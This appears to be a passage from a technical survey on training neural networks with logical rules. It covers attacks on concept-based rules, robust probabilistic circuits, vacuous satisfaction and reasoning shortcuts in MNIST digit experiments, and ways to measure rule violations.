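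Checking gradients only at data points is also risky when someone wants to hide a model's bias. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022) describes earlier work that manipulated explanations to do this. As a defence, it extends interval bounds to gradients, so an auditor can know how much an explanation could change within a region.

### Attacking a rule about concepts

A mask specifies which pixels a network should ignore, but not what the others imply. The rule "a red octagon is a stop sign" refers to concepts such as "red", which a traffic-sign classifier usually doesn't output. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, propose reading these concepts from the network's hidden layers. For each concept, they would train a small linear detector on labelled examples while keeping the network's weights fixed. A t-norm then combines the detectors' outputs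 with the class prediction to give the rule a degree of truth, and an ordinary gradient attack can search for inputs that lower it.

They distinguish three goals for an attack on an image of a stop sign:

| Target | What the altered image must achieve |
|---|---|
| The label | The network no longer predicts "stop sign" |
| The concepts | The detectors no longer find both "red" and "octagonal" |
| The rule | The detectors still find both, but the network no longer predicts "stop sign" |

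An attack on the label might succeed by making the network classify the sign as grey, in which case the rule still holds because its "if" part is false. An attack on the rule excludes such cases. Dankworth and Schwalbe expect the remaining counterexamples to be few but especially useful for retraining, because in them the network detects the concepts in the rule's "if" part but still gets the conclusion wrong.

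They also prove that every output that breaks this rule counts as a success for an attack on the label, which is the special case where the "if" part is always true. They describe this as a smaller search space, but the attack still searches the same images. Only the set of successful outputs is smaller, which could make the attack harder.

In 2025 the benefits of retraining were only hypotheses, and Dankworth and Schwalbe planned tests on handwritten digits, traffic signs and ImageNet photographs. In October 2026, Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues published results under the same main title, *Attack logics, not outputs*, from experiments on images and on a security-related task with computer code. They conclude that retraining on the new attacks improves robustness about as much as ordinary adversarial retraining and removes unwanted biases better. This supports the expected benefit for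 the network's reasoning, but not the idea that rule attacks improve ordinary robustness more.

### When the concept detector is wrong

A rule violation may come from an error in the detector. For example, an attack on the rule "if a sign is not octagonal, it is not a stop sign" can produce an image that the classifier still correctly labels a stop sign but in which the detector no longer finds an octagon. If the sign still looks octagonal to a person, the detector is wrong, and training on this counterexample could push the classifier away from the correct label.

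Such errors add up when a rule uses several concepts. If two detectors are each right for 95% of images and their errors are independent, at least one is wrong for almost 10%. Attacks make this worse because they can target the detectors as easily as the classifier. Dankworth and Schwalbe think concepts are probably easier to attack than the logic connecting them.

The detectors may also stop working after the network is retrained, because they were fitted to its old hidden layers. Dankworth and Schwalbe suggest either freezing the layers below the detectors or retraining the detectors along with the network, though retraining them requires concept labels again. They also planned to measure the detectors' accuracy after retraining, which is essential for detecting vacuous satisfaction.

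### Logic on top of predicted concepts

A network can also base its final decision entirely on predicted concepts. Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, study a model with two parts. A neural network predicts attributes of an image, such as colour and shape, and a probabilistic circuit gives the probability of each class for every combination of attributes. The model adds up the results:

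P(y | x) = Σ_a P(a | x) · P(y | a)

Here a is a combination of attributes, x is the image and y is the class. An attack on the image can change only the first factor. Suppose it lowers the probability of "red" from 0.95 to 0.20 for an octagonal sign. If the circuit gives "stop sign" a probability of 1 for red octagons and 0 for other octagons, the probability of "stop sign" also falls by 0.75. If the circuit's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5, it falls by only 0.30. Chen and Zhao prove that the class probabilities can never change more than the attribute probabilities, measured by total variation distance. The model can still fail if an attack fools the attribute network.

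Their improved version, RNPC, can tolerate some wrong attributes. A no-entry sign might have the attributes "red, circle, slash". If an attack turns "red" into "blue", the combination "blue, circle, slash" may not match any sign, but it differs from the no-entry sign in only one attribute, so RNPC counts it towards that class. If the valid combinations for different classes always differ in at least d attributes, RNPC can tolerate up to (d − 1)/2 errors, rounded down, as an error-correcting code does.

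On ordinary images, RNPC's accuracy was above 99% on all four datasets. One task was to add five handwritten digits, with each digit as an attribute. When a PGD attack changed one digit's pixels by up to 0.11, the original model's accuracy fell below 40%, while RNPC's stayed above 80%. On synthetic faces, the two models did about equally well.

On traffic signs, RNPC had no clear advantage, because attacking one attribute also changed others. All the diamond-shaped signs in the dataset were white, for example, so the attribute network may have used shape to recognise colour. Chen and Zhao then trained the attribute network on attacks against one randomly chosen attribute at a time. This reduced the attacks' effect on other attributes and made both models more robust.

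The datasets suit RNPC unusually well, because Chen and Zhao kept only combinations of attributes that were far enough apart. With unrestricted digits, 1 + 2 + 3 and 1 + 2 + 4 have different sums but differ in only one digit, so RNPC could not correct any errors. The attacks also targeted the attributes rather than the final class, and attacking the class directly might do more damage.

Tolerating too many errors makes the model useless. When Chen and Zhao set RNPC to tolerate errors in all five digits, its accuracy was 29.9% with or without attacks because its answer no longer depended on the image. No level of tolerance helps if an attack changes one sign's attributes into exactly those of another, since the circuit then applies a correct rule to false attributes.

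## Satisfying a rule without learning what it means, 2023–2026

A correct rule is of little use if the network has learned the wrong concepts, and training on the rule can cause it to learn them. For example, a network can satisfy "if A then B" by no longer predicting A. This vacuous satisfaction is the main objection to every method that rewards a network for satisfying rules.

### Which side of the rule gives way

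When a rule's body score b exceeds its head score h, the hinge loss max(0, b − h) has derivative 1 with respect to b and −1 with respect to h, so minimising it lowers b as strongly as it raises h. Minervini and Riedel acknowledge that a body probability close to 0 also minimises the loss.

In a classifier, the two pushes seldom have equal effects. The derivative of a softmax probability p with respect to its own raw score is p(1 − p). If b is 0.7 and h is 0.001, the gradient of the hinge loss is 0.21 for the body's raw score and about −0.001 for the head's. The hinge loss therefore changes the body's score about 200 times as fast as the head's, so it can hardly raise a head that the network never predicts. At the same point, the logarithmic loss from the 2019 consistency study, log b − log h, has derivatives of 0.3 and about −1, so it changes the head's score more than the body's.

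### A digit without labels

Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, trained digit classifiers on MNIST without any labelled sixes. A six turned upside down looks like a nine, so instead of labels they supplied the rule that if the rotated image is a 9, the original is a 6. Each training example combined a labelled image of another digit with an unlabelled six and its rotated copy.

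None of the labelled images is a six, so the prediction loss lowers the probability of "6" on all of them, which makes the head of this rule harder to satisfy. The easiest way for the network to satisfy the rule is to stop classifying rotated sixes as 9.

The table gives averages over ten runs. The named methods, apart from semantic loss, are systems that combine neural networks with logic. "Dual variables" is an earlier remedy, explained below, and MatLP is Takemura and Inoue's own method.

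| Method | All digits correct | Rotated sixes not called 9 | Sixes called 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 88.4% | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| Semantic loss | 76.1% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepProbLog | 87.2% | 93.7% | 0.0% |
| NeurASP | 87.6% | 98.8% | 0.0% |
| Dual variables | 83.5% | 96.9% | 0.0% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 60.5% | 99.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepStochLog | 97.0% | 35.0% | 97.7% |
| MatLP | 96.7% | 77.7% | 92.3% |

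Four of the six existing logic-based methods never recognised a six, and a fifth rarely did. A network that gets every six wrong can reach only about 90% accuracy, so the DeepProbLog and NeurASP networks, which reached 87–88%, must still have recognised most genuine nines. They had learned to tell a rotated six from a nine, which let them avoid the rule.

In the reverse task, with unlabelled nines, MatLP recognised 65.6% of the nines and DeepStochLog 96.2%, while the other five methods recognised none. MatLP was also less successful with sixes on USPS, another set of handwritten digits, where it recognised 42.4%.

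MatLP writes the rule as a ban. A flag becomes true if the network calls the rotated image 9 and does not call the original 6, and training penalises the flag. Takemura and Inoue credit the direct link between each network output and one logical statement, which they say requires nearly binary answers. Their formulas do not bear this out. MatLP uses the Łukasiewicz "and", so the flag's value is:

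max(0, b + (1 − h) − 1) = max(0, b − h)

This is the same hinge loss, which is zero even when both probabilities are 0.4. If the digit experiment used the encoding the paper describes, something else must explain the result. Takemura and Inoue point out that NeurASP failed even though it also has the direct link.

### Weighing the ways to satisfy a rule

The digit task comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (a different group from the one behind the 2019 consistency losses). Their remedy gives each way of satisfying a rule its own adjustable weight, called a dual variable:

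1. They rewrite the rule as "the rotated image is not a 9, or the image is a 6". Each option has a cost that is zero when the option holds. Suppose the costs are 0.8 and 0.7.
2. The options start with equal weights that add up to 1, so the rule costs 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.75. Both options receive a gradient, whereas taking the minimum would adjust only the cheaper one.
3. The network takes a descent step on the prediction loss plus a rule term, whose main part is μ²/(2δ²). Here μ is the rule's cost for one example and δ² controls the rule's importance.
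4. The method sets δ² to the average cost in the batch, but never below 0.01. At an average cost of 0.5, the factor multiplying μ² is 1. When the average falls to 0.05, the factor rises to 10, so nobody has to choose the rule's weight by hand.
5. The option weights shift towards the cheaper option. With a step size of 0.5, they become 0.475 and 0.525. For conditions joined by "and", they shift towards the more costly one.

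The next table gives results from Li and colleagues on MNIST, averaged over five runs. The last column is the share of sixes on which the network broke the rule.

| Training | All digits correct | Rotated sixes called 9 | Sixes called 6 | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 89.4% | 72.6% | 0.0% | 72.6% |
| DL2 | 89.3% | 8.7% | 0.0% | 8.7% |
| Semantic loss | 85.5% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
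| Dual variables | 98.8% | 50.3% | 97.7% | 1.1% |

The network trained with semantic loss satisfied the rule almost as often as the one trained with the new method (97.0% against 98.9%), but it learned nothing about sixes. The new method did teach its network about sixes, although it also made the network less likely to classify rotated sixes as 9. On USPS, that network classified 80.2% of digits correctly, close to the 82.1% of a network trained with all the labels.

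The method also did well on tasks without a missing class. In a task where a network predicted distances in a graph, with symmetry and the triangle inequality as the rules, the method reduced the mean squared error from 8.90 to 7.09 and raised rule satisfaction from 43.9% to 69.0%. DL2 raised rule satisfaction almost as much, to 65.3%, but increased the error to 14.21.

However, the option weights move towards whichever option has the lower cost, whether or not it is the intended meaning. If the costs were 0.4 for "not a 9" and 0.99 for "a 6", the weights would move towards "not a 9", the shortcut. Li and colleagues prove that a cost of zero means the rule holds, and that a stricter formula never has a lower cost than a looser one, but neither result determines how the network will satisfy the rule.

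Takemura and Inoue could not reproduce the remedy's success. In their runs it recognised 0.0% of sixes, against 97.7% in the original experiment. They trained for 5 passes over 10,000 examples, while Li and colleagues trained for 60 passes. Short training may explain the failure, because the option weights need time to become unequal. Still, the only evidence that the remedy works on this task comes from its developers' own experiment.

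### When several meanings fit the rules

A network can also satisfy a rule non-vacuously with the wrong concepts, for example by calling every 2 a 3 and every 3 a 2 in a sum. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) study when a set of rules excludes such shortcuts in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*. They treat a network's concepts as a mapping from its outputs to labels, and look for every mapping that satisfies the rules. The rules determine what the concepts mean only if the intended mapping is the only one that satisfies them.

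Four outputs, n₀ to n₃, should mean 0, 1, 2 and 3, and must satisfy two rules, n₀ + n₃ = 3 and n₁ + n₂ = 3. Eight mappings satisfy both rules, even if each label must be used exactly once. The pair (n₀, n₃) can be (0, 3), (3, 0), (1, 2) or (2, 1), and n₁ and n₂ can take the remaining two labels in either order. Labelling n₁ as 1 leaves two mappings (the paper's introduction gives four, but its worked example gives two). Labelling n₀ as 0 as well leaves only the intended mapping.

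For the rules to determine a unique meaning, exchanging two labels in a valid mapping must always break a rule, because otherwise the exchange would produce a second valid mapping. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose three outputs should mean 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require each to be one more than the previous output, counting 0 as the successor of 2. Any exchange of two labels breaks a rule, yet (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all satisfy the rules. These rules link all three outputs, so linking the concepts together is not sufficient either. Takemura and colleagues leave open which conditions would be sufficient.

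The third example, MNIST-Half, trains a network on four sums of digit images: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. If two digits may share a label, the network can satisfy all four sums by reading 2, 3 and 4 correctly, but also by reading them as 3, 2 and 3 or as 4, 1 and 2. Requiring a different label for each digit leaves only the correct reading.

This explains a result of Takemura and Inoue, who trained networks on these sums without that requirement. MatLP and NeurASP both reached 41.1% accuracy. Zeros and ones make up 41.2% of the relevant test images, and both wrong readings label only these correctly, so the networks had almost certainly learned one of the wrong readings. Logic Tensor Networks scored 19.1%, about what a network would score by always answering 0. They failed to satisfy the rules, since every valid reading labels both zeros and ones correctly.

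Adding the sum 0 + 2 = 2 leaves only one possible meaning for the 2, and therefore for the 3 and the 4. NeurASP's accuracy rose to 97.4%, but MatLP's rose only to 68.3%, and MatLP needed two more sums to reach 99.5%. When the same rules were written in a more compact form, NeurASP stayed at 41.1%. So even when the rules allow only one meaning, the network may not learn it.

Checking whether a rule allows unintended meanings for a network's outputs is coNP-complete, so it can take very long in the worst case. But on eight benchmark tasks, a solver limited to 10,000 alternatives finished in under a second. Even with a different label for each output, it found unintended mappings in six of the eight tasks. For BDD-OIA, a driving task with 21 outputs, a repair procedure had to specify the meaning of all 21, so the simplified rules in that test contributed almost nothing to determining them.

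### Does searching for counterexamples help?

Training on the counterexamples that a search finds could teach the network the rule's head (its conclusion), but the weight update can also remove them by lowering the truth value of the body (its condition). Neither digit study used a search, but their training images were already mostly counterexamples. Networks trained only on labels classified about 70% of rotated sixes as 9 and never classified a six as 6. Training with most rule losses made the body false, so finding more counterexamples would probably not have helped.

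A search can make the two pushes more even. At b = 0.99 and h = 0.01, the gradient for each raw score has a magnitude of about 0.01, which is weak and still no stronger for the head.

The outcome depends more on whether something prevents training from changing the truth value of the rule's body. Labelled examples can do this, as can using a body that refers only to the inputs or whose truth value is already known. The Gödel implication also leaves the body unchanged, but this is harmful when the network's prediction for the body is wrong, as in the earlier example of the boy at the water fountain.

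### What a fall in violations leaves open

The 2018 study does not show how many violations were corrected by withdrawing a contradiction and how many by adding one. Minervini and Riedel count how often the body of each rule held, but only for networks that had not yet trained with the rules. For networks that had, the main text reports only the percentage of violations, and only for ESIM. The higher accuracy on hand-labelled pairs suggests that most corrections were right, but does not distinguish between the two kinds.

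The 2017 results described earlier are mostly rankings of facts, which can stay the same even if training lowers the scores for a rule's body. For example, multiplying a DistMult relation vector by 0.1 would shrink every score for that relation tenfold without changing the rankings. However, Minervini and colleagues also found that facts implied by the rules moved up the rankings. Lowering the body's scores alone would not cause that, so the heads must have improved to some extent.

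Measuring how often the rule's body holds, and how often the network violates the rule when it does, would resolve much of the ambiguity if both were measured on the same inputs before and after training. The second measure is the conditional violation rate from the 2019 study. In the digit task, this rate exposes the shortcut. DL2 reduced violations from 72.6% to 8.7% of sixes, but its network still broke the rule every time it called a rotated six a 9. With dual variables, the network broke it in about 2% of such cases.

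The conditional rate can also be misleading if the network keeps asserting the body only in easy cases. A more direct test would be to check, for each grounding that broke the rule before training, whether the network later accepted the head or rejected the body. Some rejections are correct, so people would also have to label a sample of the bodies.
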